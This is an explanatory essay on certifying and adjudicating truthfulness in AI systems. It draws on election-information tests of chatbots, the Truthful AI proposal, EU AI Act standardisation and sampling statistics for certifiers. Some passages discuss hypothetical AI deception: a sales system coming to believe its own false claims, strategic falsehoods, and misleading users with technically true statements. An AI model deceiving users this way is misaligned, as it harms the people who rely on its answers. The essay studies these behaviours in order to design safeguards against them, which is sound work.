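# Institutions for enforcing truthfulness standards on AI systems, and what existing certifiers, auditors and reviewers teach

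## What a truthfulness standard is and which institutions it needs

A truthfulness standard for AI is a set of criteria for how closely a system's statements must match the world. It usually includes a minimum that every system in a given field has to meet. To be effective, a standard needs institutions to write it, test systems against it, rule on complaints and act when a system falls short. Institutions already do comparable work for company accounts, scientific papers, news reports and consumer goods.

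Election deadlines are a convenient first case because the right answer is in a statute. Arizona officials compare the signature on a mailed ballot with the one on file. If they could not verify a signature in the 2026 elections, the voter had until five calendar days after Election Day to fix the problem. In June 2026, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit, asked six chatbots about this deadline in English and Spanish. Every model except Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash gave an older limit of five business days (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). Election Day was Tuesday 3 November, so a voter who relied on the chatbots' deadline of Tuesday the 10th and turned up on Monday the 9th would have missed the real deadline, Sunday the 8th.

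The developers could have prevented this by checking their models against the 2026 rules. A voter probably would not have noticed the error, because an outdated deadline looks the same as a current one. Arizona's election office could have noticed it, and ISD did. It is much harder to say who could have punished anyone, since a nonprofit like ISD can only publish its findings and make recommendations.

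### Truthfulness, honesty and negligent falsehood

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from a 2021 proposal. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate two properties that everyday speech runs together. A system is truthful if its statements match the world, whatever the system "believes". It is honest if its statements match its own beliefs, which may be wrong. They write these properties, and one more, as conditions on every statement S:

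- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. Honesty alone does not guarantee truthfulness. A chatbot that believed the old Arizona rule would have answered honestly, and the voter would still have missed the deadline.

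Evans and colleagues chose truthfulness as the standard to enforce, mainly because outsiders can check it by comparing a statement with the facts. To check honesty, they would have to know what the system believes, and it is unclear what beliefs, if any, a language model has. A developer could also evade an honesty rule by building a system whose inner workings nobody can interpret.

An honesty rule could also reward self-deception. Suppose a company trains a sales system to make claims that sell, and penalises it only for saying things it does not believe. The system can avoid the penalty and keep selling by coming to believe its own false claims. A truthfulness rule would still penalise those claims because they are false.

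This choice means assessors no longer have to work out what a system believes, but they do need the ground truth, meaning the answer they will treat as correct when they grade a statement. That is easy to establish for the Arizona deadline but not for the effect of minimum wages on employment, and whoever settles such questions holds a power that political factions will want to capture. Evans and colleagues would keep honesty tests as a supplement and let systems take almost any position on unsettled questions as long as they express suitable doubt.

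The proposed standard is also narrow, covering only false statements, which a system can always avoid by staying silent. A broadly truthful system would never mislead with true statements and would be open about the limits of its knowledge, but those qualities are too vague to enforce. The standard therefore leaves out much of what voters need. In ISD's English tests of ordinary voter questions, 12% of answers were outdated or inaccurate, and another 16% were essentially correct but omitted something important, such as a deadline.

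A second test shows that a system can avoid factual errors while leaving out relevant information. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports no factual errors in 402 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries in early 2026. Yet ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates in 88.9% of its answers about governors' races, and at least 79 of Google's responses were only lists of links, with no prose that could have been wrong.

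No system avoids every error, so Evans and colleagues target negligent falsehoods, which are statements that AI systems of the day could have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. This standard allows for assessors often being unsure what is false, and it does not penalise a system for repeating an error found in every available source. The acceptable risk of falsehood can differ between, say, legal advice and television recommendations, and can fall as the technology improves. Evans and colleagues worry most about strategic falsehoods, which a system selects because they benefit the speaker. A rule against all negligent falsehoods covers these without any inquiry into the system's motives.

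To judge the Arizona answer negligent, an adjudicator would have to find both that it was likely false and that a system of mid-2026 could have detected this. Gemini avoided the old deadline, which suggests that the others could have too. But De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that current information was hard to find, since all the models did rather poorly on Arizona. Evans and colleagues would penalise nobody if a model had good reason to trust a source that turned out to be wrong. Otherwise, they would hold responsible either the developer or the "principal", their term for whoever deploys and instructs the system.

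### Why a stricter standard for AI than for people

People make careless mistakes and tell white lies, mostly without legal consequence. Laws against falsehood often require proof that the speaker intended to deceive, that the falsehood did harm, or both. A rule against all negligent falsehoods is much stricter. Evans and colleagues argued for applying such a rule to AI systems in 2021, when GPT-3 was their main example of a capable system and AI-written text was still fairly rare.

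They argue in part that the usual restraints on lying work badly on machines. A court that must find an intention to deceive has little evidence to use when the speaker is a language model. It can consider the company's intent instead, but the company did not choose the words and can plausibly call them an accident. Concern for reputation may not restrain software. Spreading lies on a large scale has usually required helpers, any of whom might reveal the scheme, and automation removes the need for them. These are reasons not to rely on laws that require proof of intent, but they are weaker objections to a statute that penalises misleading statements whatever the speaker meant.

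The other part is that a truthfulness standard would be easier to enforce on AI systems than on people. Developers might one day build systems that nobody can induce to lie, and assessors could examine a system before its public release, neither of which is possible with a person. Companies could record everything a system says, which for people would mean constant surveillance, and software could do much of the checking. It is also easier to judge whether a statement is true than whether it did harm. In the Arizona example, the statute shows whether the answer is true. To show harm, someone would have to find a voter who read the answer, believed it, and arrived too late to vote because of it.

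Five years later, the evidence on how hard truthfulness standards are to meet and check is mixed. Evans and colleagues admitted that nobody yet knew how to build systems that consistently meet high standards. In ISD's test, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of ordinary voter questions in English. Meta's Muse Spark managed 61%, and every model did worse in Spanish. ISD used a language model to flag possible errors in these answers, but seven analysts still coded the answers by hand. For leading questions built around false claims, a model graded the answers, and people reviewed a 5% sample and judged the grading between 92% and 100% accurate.

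The higher bar faces objections even if it proves affordable. Some falsehoods are useful because they protect whistleblowers and undercover police or comfort people. Evans and colleagues answer that a system can decline to comment, label fiction as fiction, or operate under a licensed exception. Another objection is that people will rely more heavily on certified systems, so the remaining errors may do greater damage. Evans and colleagues expect total harm to fall anyway, but in 2021 that was a guess. They also argue that limits on AI leave human speech free. This argument weakens as AI produces more of what people read, and they warn that a badly chosen standard could gradually make human beliefs more rigid.

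### Who does what

A working system needs people to do several separate jobs. A standard-setter writes the requirements. A standard for election information, for example, might require a chatbot to state the rule in force on the day a voter asks, or to send the voter to the state's official website. A certifier assesses a whole system against the standard, usually before release. An adjudicator rules on particular statements after someone challenges them. An enforcer imposes consequences, such as a fine, an order to correct the answer or the loss of a certificate.

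Accreditors oversee the assessors by formally recognizing which certifiers are competent and independent. Without accreditation, a developer could shop around for the most lenient certifier. Accreditors can also accredit auditors, the outside assessors who check a company's claims and practices, often with access to non-public information. Conformity assessment is the legal and engineering term for any procedure that shows whether a product meets a standard or legal requirement, including certification.

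One organisation can do several of these jobs. A platform company might write its own rules, judge complaints and remove offenders. This is quick, but it leaves nobody to check the platform. Evans and colleagues also imagine bodies that test released systems and publish what they find, as consumer groups do with products. ISD and States United did roughly this in 2026.

Most of the design choices depend on how much weight to give the certifier relative to the adjudicator. The table builds on the comparison by Evans and colleagues.

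| | Certification | Adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs to know | How the whole system behaves, which takes extensive access before release; whether the company then releases the same system | What the system said and in what context; what the truth was at the time |
| What it can miss | Facts that change after the test; questions that no tester asked | Falsehoods that nobody recognises or reports; conversations that nobody recorded |
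| How people can abuse it | By certifying only systems that repeat approved views; by shutting out new designs | By censoring claims one at a time; by punishing original ideas |

Arizona illustrates both blind spots. Early in 2026 the state moved its primary election from 4 August to 21 July, and in June Muse Spark was still giving the August date. A certifier checking answers in December 2025 would have marked the August date correct. An adjudicator could have caught the error in June, but only after a complaint, and a voter who trusts the answer has no reason to complain. For this reason, Evans and colleagues find a combination of certification and adjudication attractive.

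### Optional schemes, mandatory schemes and walled gardens

In an optional scheme, developers apply for a certificate and display it to customers. The certifier can also hear complaints about certified systems and withdraw certificates from those that fail the standard. Such a scheme depends on demand, because developers have little reason to pay for a certificate if customers do not care about it or cannot tell a rigorous certificate from a meaningless one.

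A mandatory scheme covers every AI system in some domain, so users don't need to look for a certificate. The domain might be an industry, such as travel sales, or a whole country, with licensed exceptions for researchers who study untruthful systems. Wider coverage brings larger benefits but also makes a badly written rule more harmful.

Evans and colleagues thought that how well mandates work would depend on the number of capable systems. A government or a large customer can put pressure on each developer if there are only a few. If there are many, some will be beyond the reach of any one country's law, and some will serve customers who want a system that lies. ISD's six models already came from six developers, one of them the Chinese company DeepSeek.

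Evans and colleagues suggest getting around this with a walled garden, a space such as an app store whose owner decides what may enter. The owner can demand a certificate from every developer, including foreign ones, and can remove an app without going to court. But a voter can bypass the store by opening a chatbot in a web browser. The owner may also offer its own product in the store, as Google does with Gemini, and then it sets the terms for its competitors.

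### What to ask of an analogy

An institution that works in another field is a useful model for AI only if the conditions that let it succeed also hold for AI. Four of these conditions are worth checking.

The first is agreed facts. On most political questions no office holds the answer, but elections are a favourable case because, as States United point out, the office that publishes a registration deadline also administers it. ISD could therefore write its answer key from official sources before grading began. It still had to follow court rulings as well as statutes. Models failed a Pennsylvania question because a 2025 ruling had changed what happens to a mail ballot with a missing or wrong date.

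Tests must also be repeatable. A product laboratory can test one kettle because the factory makes the others the same way. A chatbot can give materially different answers to the same question, and ISD asked each question only once. ISD's 12% and the zero that States United found a few months earlier came from different questions, models and grading rules, so neither is a general error rate for chatbots. Answers may also differ between users. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that researchers studying this were still working out how to analyse their data rigorously.

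Companies can dispute whether a test examined the right product. In October 2026 a study of seven chatbots found that Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information on a third of voting questions. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used its interface for software developers. The nonprofit behind the study said it had compared the results with the web version and found similar answers. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's report of the exchange.

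Assessors need independence, which depends on who chooses them, who pays them and who gives them access to the systems they assess. Meta offered no developer interface comparable to the other companies', so ISD's analysts had to type their questions into its chatbot by hand. They warn that the chatbot's results are not directly comparable with the rest.

Finally, a truthfulness standard needs real penalties. In July 2024, within hours of Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race, Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, wrongly stated that the deadline for candidates to get on the ballot had passed in nine states. It repeated the claim for more than a week, until it was corrected on 31 July. The Minnesota Secretary of State (2024) and four counterparts then wrote to Musk, asking that Grok direct election questions to a nonpartisan voting website. The letter named no penalty, but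 X changed the chatbot later in August, as Fernando (2024) reported. X had nothing to gain from the error, however. A letter is unlikely to persuade a company that makes money from a falsehood to correct it.

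## Writing the standard: what it must specify and who writes it

To prevent errors like the one about Arizona's deadline, a standard needs more than a rule that chatbots must not give voters false information. Before a certifier can apply that rule, the drafter has to decide whether one wrong date fails a whole answer, how many failures are too many, and how to treat a chatbot that declines to answer, and each decision changes which systems pass.

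### What to count and how much to allow

Assessors can count errors by answer, by sentence or by claim. Suppose every claim a chatbot makes has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, and each answer contains 20 claims. Its error rate is 2% if assessors count claims, but 33% if they count answers with at least one false claim. Counting answers suits a voter, who may act on a single wrong date. But it encourages developers to keep answers short, even where people need detail. If assessors count claims, a developer can lower the error rate by padding answers with obvious truths. Sentences are easy to separate, but one sentence can contain several claims.

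An answer can also be too likely to be false even when each statement in it meets the standard. Suppose a standard treats a statement as negligent if its risk of being false is above 20%. Three independent claims with a 10% risk each would all pass, but a user who combines them believes something with a 27% risk of being false, which would fail as a single statement. To prevent this, the drafter can tell assessors to grade the overall conclusion of an answer as well as its parts.

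The standard must also specify how to judge loose language. "There were no guns at the rally" is false if one person carried a gun, but many listeners would take it to mean there were hardly any. Adding "whatsoever" rules out that looser reading and makes the falsehood worse. Without a written rule, assessors could judge their opponents' statements more strictly than their allies'.

The pass mark matters at least as much as the unit. In ISD's English test, all six models would have passed if the standard had required 60% of answers to be accurate and complete, and none would have passed at 90%. A drafter who sets a percentage also has to specify the kind of questions it applies to, or developers will choose easy ones.

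A system can avoid falsehood by refusing to answer, so the drafter must decide how refusals count. Given 100 questions, a bold system might answer all of them and get 10 wrong, while a cautious one might answer 50 and get one wrong. The cautious system gets 2% of its answers wrong, compared with 10% for the bold one, but it gives 49 correct answers instead of 90. A standard could set a maximum for wrong answers and a separate minimum for useful ones. It could also accept a refusal that sends the voter to an official website.

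The drafter can start with questions whose answers nobody seriously disputes. Chatbots still get many of these wrong, so even a standard limited to them could do some good. On unsettled questions, Evans and colleagues ask only for suitable doubt. A system could say that a high minimum wage does not seem to reduce employment in most places, though many people disagree, but it could not flatly state that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment. Someone has to decide which questions are unsettled, however, and partisans disagree about that as well. Joe Collman, in a long critique of the proposal, adds that expressing doubt can itself mislead. If a system that is usually well informed claims to have no idea about a subject, listeners may conclude that the accepted view is shaky.

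Finally, the limit has to tighten as systems improve. A drafter could schedule each reduction in advance, which is predictable but requires guessing how fast the technology will progress. Or the drafter could tie the limit to the best current system. In ISD's English test, the best model fell short on 11% of questions. A limit of twice that rate would have been 22%, and Meta's Muse Spark, at 39%, would have failed. But under this approach companies would not know the limit until the tests were over, and the leading developer would in effect set it for its competitors. In either case, the figure belongs in an annex that the standard-setter can revise quickly, because writing a full standard can be slow. The first European standard for AI to gain legal force took more than three years.

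### Which errors matter most

Two systems with the same error rate can differ in how badly they err. Evans and colleagues drafted a protocol for "counting microlies", which they left out of *Truthful AI*. It raises the falsity of each statement to the fourth power. If falsity runs from 0 to 1 and assessors add up the results, the total for n statements is:

f₁⁴ + f₂⁴ + … + fₙ⁴

A statement that is certainly false has a falsity of 1 and scores 1. A statement that is 75% true has a falsity of 0.25 and scores 0.25⁴, or about 0.004, so four of them add up to about 0.016. Without the exponent, the four would add up to 1, the same score as the certainly false statement.

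With an exponent of two, 16 statements that are each 75% true would weigh as much as one certain falsehood. With an exponent of four, it would take 256. One author called four a best guess from a few examples, and probably not the ideal value. A drafter would also have to define "75% true", which could mean that a claim is partly right or that assessors think it is probably right.

Collman objects that the degree of falsity is a poor measure of harm. A chatbot that puts the population of the United States at three billion makes a bigger error than one that puts it at 370 million, but fewer people will believe the bigger error. Penalties based on falsity can therefore lead developers to increase harm. Suppose large and small errors do the same expected harm, because people spot large ones more easily. Suppose also that each occurs at a rate of 1 in 2,000, and that a developer can halve the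 rate of one only by doubling the rate of the other. If large errors carry four times the penalty, the developer minimizes its expected penalties by halving the large errors and doubling the small ones. The combined rate rises from 2 to 2.5 in 2,000, so users suffer 25% more harm.

Harm from a particular error is hard to prove, but a standard's drafters can weight subjects in advance, so that a wrong voting deadline counts for more than a wrong film release date.

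### True statements that mislead

Collman's main objection is that a rule against literal falsehood leaves a system free to mislead people with true statements. A system that a company trained to sell would still gain from misleading customers. It might tell a customer that most people who took a supplement for a cold felt better within a week, which is true because most colds clear up by then. Collman compares the rule to forbidding a strong chess program to give checkmate with its queen. The program would still beat ordinary players in other ways.

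A certificate could then make matters worse, because customers who learn that a system almost never states falsehoods will probably trust it more, including when it misleads them with true statements. Collman expects truthfulness standards introduced in the near term to do more harm than good, but admits to not having argued that this particular effect is probable.

The objection is strongest where a developer profits from misleading people. The developers of the chatbots in ISD's test had nothing to gain from giving voters an old deadline, and a rule against that error would have given them no reason to deceive voters in some other way. But a certificate for accuracy might still lead voters to trust the chatbots too much and not check for omissions like those ISD found.

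To limit the damage, Collman would call certified systems "credible" instead of "truthful", because assessors can confirm only that a system rarely states blatant untruths. Collman would also show users the worst manipulation the standard still permits, ideally by letting them experience it somewhere harmless.

Testers can also ask a system whether its last answer was misleading. The reply is another statement, so the standard covers it. Evans and colleagues call this truthfulness amplification. It suits testing before release better than everyday use, because users will rarely think to ask. A system that knows its users well could also predict who won't. For subjects where omissions do the most damage, the standard could list what a complete answer must contain. For Arizona's signature rule, the list might be the deadline, the way to fix the problem and the office to contact.

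### Standards for outputs and standards for processes

These rules all apply to what a system states. A standard can instead cover how an organisation produces and checks its statements. The Journalism Trust Initiative, launched by the press-freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders, does this for news. Its criteria include whether an outlet discloses its owners and corrects its mistakes, but not whether each article is true. Assessors can check these things without deciding who is right about a disputed story, so the standard is harder to use for censorship. But an outlet can follow every procedure and still publish falsehoods.

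The first standard supporting the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems by risk, also deals with process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes its requirements for a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to control its own work. The standard applies to AI providers in every sector. A company with a good system might check its chatbot's answers against current law before each election. That could have caught the Arizona error even if no outside assessor knew the deadline.

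Process standards are not interchangeable. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, already had a management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001. The European Commission ruled it unsuitable for the AI Act because its concept of risk and its overall objective differed too much from the Act's.

For most other standards under the Act, the Commission's checklist asks for rules about a product's design and properties, not about a company's competence or resources. It also asks for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. A bare rule against false information would fail the wording requirement.

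### How a European standard gains legal force

Since 1985, EU product laws have often stated only essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards organisations. The European Commission described the procedure in February 2026, in reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For AI it works as follows:

1. The Commission sends a request to recognised standards organisations. In May 2023 it asked CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation, for AI standards.
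2. A technical committee writes the drafts. CEN and CENELEC had set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) for this in June 2021. Seven Commission officials follow its work as observers, but they have no vote and do not draft.
3. The committee puts each draft out to public enquiry, when anyone with an interest can comment. The national standards bodies that belong to CEN and CENELEC vote on it.
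4. The Commission checks the finished text against the law and its own request. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.
5. From then on, regulators must presume that a company following this harmonised standard complies with the legal requirements it covers. National governments and the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

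Under this procedure, the Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the law, but it cannot rewrite the technical content. If it rejects a standard, it can write its own "common specifications", though in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for the work in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes what they then called an exceptional decision to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would receive them for information and final comments. This probably saved time, but it also left much of the drafting to fewer people.

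The quality management standard gained legal force on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The other standards the Commission had requested were still in development that month.

### What the AI Act requires on accuracy

Article 15 is the part of the AI Act closest to a truthfulness standard. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which it does not quantify, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. Accuracy here covers much more than true statements. For a system that screens job applicants, it could mean how often the system sorts people correctly.

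The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed linking their start to the availability of standards and other support, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reported. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated 8 July 2026, then amended the Act. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to systems for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and education. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products.

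An ordinary chatbot that answers a voter's question will usually fall outside both groups. Separate obligations apply to the general-purpose model behind it, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for such models. The Commission instead points developers to a code of practice, but developers who follow it are not presumed to comply with the law.

Two drafts deal with accuracy directly. The first is prEN 18229, a draft European standard ("prEN") that sets out a framework for trustworthy AI. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute, lists "Accuracy and robustness" as Part 2 and gives 6 January 2026 as the end of the comment period. But StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy alone as Part 4, so the drafters seem to have split the subject.

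Part 2 is meant to provide high-level requirements for AI systems in general and a method for adapting them to particular stakeholders, domains or applications. That approach makes sense for a text that has to cover both hiring software and medical devices. But it may also pass the decision about how many errors to allow from the law to the standard, and from the standard to the company. Unless the final text sets limits, providers could choose their own and still be presumed to comply.

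ISO/IEC DIS 23282 is closer to what a chatbot standard would need, because it covers methods for evaluating the accuracy of systems that process natural language. JTC 21 is working on it alongside ISO and IEC committees, and Germany's standards body, DIN, held a public enquiry on the draft from 4 September to 4 November 2026 (DIN 2026). A shared method would make it easier to compare results such as those of ISD and States United, but someone would still have to choose the pass mark.

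The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found fault with the level of detail in their requirements and with how the standards related to one another. JTC 21 has since prepared an explanatory guide, but StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* states that the guide will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity.

### Who sits on the committee

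Setting an error limit takes technical knowledge, but it also means deciding how many wrong answers the public should tolerate. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, argued that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights, although EU lawmakers were relying on them to fill in the details. In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work on AI. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants disclose their clients.

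Nobody outside the committee can easily check the charge of dominance. The European Commission replied that it held no official statistics on members' affiliations, and JTC 21's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission cited a survey, launched inside the committee in March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This is some evidence against the complaint, but "independents" may include the consultants whose clients the campaigners wanted to know about, and a head count doesn't show who writes the text. The Commission also defended industry's central role, arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards.

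As a partial counterweight, the EU funds four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and trade unions in standards work of all kinds. Average annual grants range from €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards. Small Business Standards leads the JTC 21 working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation, ANEC, has experts in every working group, while the environmental organisation mostly monitors the work. The Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part.

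Much of the work is confidential. CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with the bodies involved, and their code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about who else took part. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that the public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. In the Commission's view, the ruling covers a standard only after it is cited in the Official Journal. Drafts and minutes have no legal effect before then, and releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. That is a plausible reading of the ruling, but it leaves the public with little information about how a standard was decided. If a truthfulness standard allowed an error rate of 5%, readers could see that figure but not who had argued for 2% or why that proposal was rejected.

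In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require the release of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Her decision of 25 November, which the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises, found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged it to press those bodies for more openness and made a series of suggestions.

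Her finding concerns the Commission's conduct, so it does not show that the committee is balanced. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own rules, and suggestions to the Commission do not bind them, but new legislation could. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reported in October that the Commission has proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standardisation. Lawmakers could use the new regulation to make standards bodies publish their minutes and their experts' affiliations.

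## Testing a system against the standard, before and after release

Suppose a finished standard says that fewer than 1% of a chatbot's answers about voting rules may be wrong. To check a chatbot against that limit, a certifier would work through seven steps:

1. Draw questions that resemble the ones voters ask.
2. Keep them secret from the developer.
3. Collect answers through the interface that voters use.
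4. Split each answer into claims.
5. Grade the claims against the ground truth.
6. Estimate the error rate and its uncertainty.
7. Repeat the test after each update.

### Choosing the questions

Developers know best what people ask their systems. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood. Requests for help in choosing how to vote were far more common when the subject was a ballot measure or a judge's election, and testers have no answer key for that kind of advice.

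A certifier could ask developers for anonymised samples of these questions, but a developer could leave out the ones its system handles badly. Outside researchers use substitutes. For its October 2026 test of seven chatbots, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). This avoids relying on the developers, though people may write differently to a chatbot than in a search box.

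The questions also need answers that an assessor can grade. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study of what language models know, accepts a question only if it is self-contained and has exactly one correct answer that does not change over time. The last condition would rule out most voting deadlines. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which describes a suite of factuality tests, avoids this by putting a date in the question, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?" Voters rarely include a date, so it is more realistic to ask the question as a voter would and to date the answer key, with each entry giving the rule, its official source and the period when it applied.

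Democracy Works, a nonprofit, already supplies structured election data to AI platforms, according to its *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On*. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says that ChatGPT would display information from Democracy Works to American voters from autumn 2026. If a certifier used the same data as its answer key, it would mark the chatbot's answer correct even when it repeated an error in the data, so someone would still have to check the key against statutes and with election offices.

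Many researchers choose questions that leading models get wrong, because easy questions do not separate the best models. This is sensible for ranking models, but it is a poor way to measure how often ordinary users get wrong answers. To measure that, the certifier needs a random sample in which common questions appear more often than rare ones. It could separately test rare questions with serious consequences, such as those from voters overseas.

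The certifier needs to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that knows them can fix those answers and ignore the rest. The questions don't stay secret for long, since asking a chatbot a question reveals it to the company that runs the chatbot, so the certifier needs a steady supply of new ones. Voting rules can provide that supply, since 20 rules in 50 states make 1,000 combinations. The certifier can then publish the old questions and answers so that outsiders can check its grading.

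### Collecting and grading the answers

AI developers often offer a model both through a public app or website and through an interface for software developers. The developer interface makes it easy to ask thousands of questions automatically, but it may leave out features of the public version, such as ChatGPT's voting information from Democracy Works. In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers and other experts tested five models through developer interfaces. The organisers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that these interfaces do not always give the same answers as the web versions.

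States United instead used the free version of ChatGPT and Google's AI search, which it ran both in a private browser window and from an account with a history of searches sceptical of elections. A certifier could add paid accounts and Spanish-language users. It should also save every answer with the date and any links or panels on the screen.

Next, the certifier splits the answers into claims. A chatbot might tell an Arizona voter that officials compare signatures, that she can fix a mismatch, and that she has five business days after the election to do so. Only the last claim was false in 2026. Recording each claim separately lets the certifier calculate an error rate by claim or by answer, whichever the standard requires.

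People can grade the claims, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, a majority of the expert raters in the 2024 test judged about half of the responses inaccurate. For larger tests, researchers usually have a language model compare each answer with the key.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) looked for answers that such a grader grades inconsistently. They had it grade each answer ten times, with its randomness turned up, and read the answers whose grades varied most. Some were correct but contained extra information, while others hedged or said that the information did not exist. One gave an astronomer's rate of work as 180 stars an hour when the key had 200. For numbers like this, Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range to the key. A certifier can do the same before a test and settle the doubtful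 cases in writing, before it knows which companies will benefit.

The answer key can be wrong. At one stage, Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions, mostly because the question was ambiguous or sources disagreed about the answer. Under a 1% error limit, an answer key with mistakes in even 1% of its entries could fail a chatbot that made no errors.

### How many answers a certifier needs

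If a certifier checks 299 independent answers from a chatbot and finds no error, it can say with 95% confidence that the chatbot's true error rate is below 1%. When the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent answers contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, this chance first falls below 5% when n reaches 299.

However, this test also fails most chatbots that meet the standard. A chatbot with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass only about 22% of the time. Even one with a rate of 0.1% would fail about a quarter of the time. The certifier can solve this by collecting more answers and allowing some errors. With about 1,940 answers and up to 12 errors allowed, a chatbot at the 1% limit still has only a 5% chance of passing, but one at 0.5% passes about 82% of the time.

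These figures assume independent answers. A certifier breaks that assumption if it reaches its total faster by asking each question in ten wordings. A chatbot that has the wrong deadline will probably give it in most of the ten answers, so the extra wordings add less information than new questions would. If the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.5, the certifier has to multiply the number of answers by about 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, or 5.5. Instead of 299 answers it needs about 1,650, from 165 questions in ten wordings each. It would do better to ask 299 different questions once each. Rewording is still useful for testing whether a chatbot's accuracy depends on how people phrase things.

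The same arithmetic applies to published tests. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each model 15 ordinary questions in each of ten states, or 150 in English. GPT-5.5's score of 89% therefore has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, and more if a model that misunderstands a rule in one state tends to misunderstand it in others.

States United found no factual errors in 402 responses, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.7%. Excluding the 79 or more responses that were only lists of links raises that upper limit to at least 0.9%. The responses also came from two companies' products, so at least one company had too few responses to pass the 299-answer test on its own.

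### What an imperfect grader does to the result

Grading errors matter most when the chatbot makes few errors. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and a grader catches 90% of wrong answers but also flags 2% of correct ones. The grader then correctly flags 0.9% of all answers and wrongly flags another 1.98%. The measured error rate is about 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the flagged answers are correct. With this grader, a chatbot that made no errors at all would have about a 1 in 400 chance of getting through 299 answers without a flag.

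A certifier that knows the grader's weaknesses can correct for them:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In this example, that gives (2.88 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2), or 1%. But a small mistake in estimating the grader's false-flag rate can move a chatbot across the limit. If that rate were really 1.5%, the true error rate would be about 1.6%, and if it were 2.5%, about 0.4%.

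Having people check every flagged answer is safer. In a test of 10,000 answers, they would read 288, remove the 198 false flags and leave 90 real errors. The grader would still have missed 10 errors among the other 9,712 answers, and a random sample of 500 of those would contain at least one of them only about 40% of the time. The certifier can instead estimate the share of errors the grader misses by planting answers known to be false and counting how many it catches.

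ISD's automated grading of leading questions is 92% to 100% accurate. That is good enough to show that a chatbot fails on 10% or 20% of its answers, but grading with accuracy near 92% could not be used to enforce a 1% limit on failures.

### What the benchmarks measure

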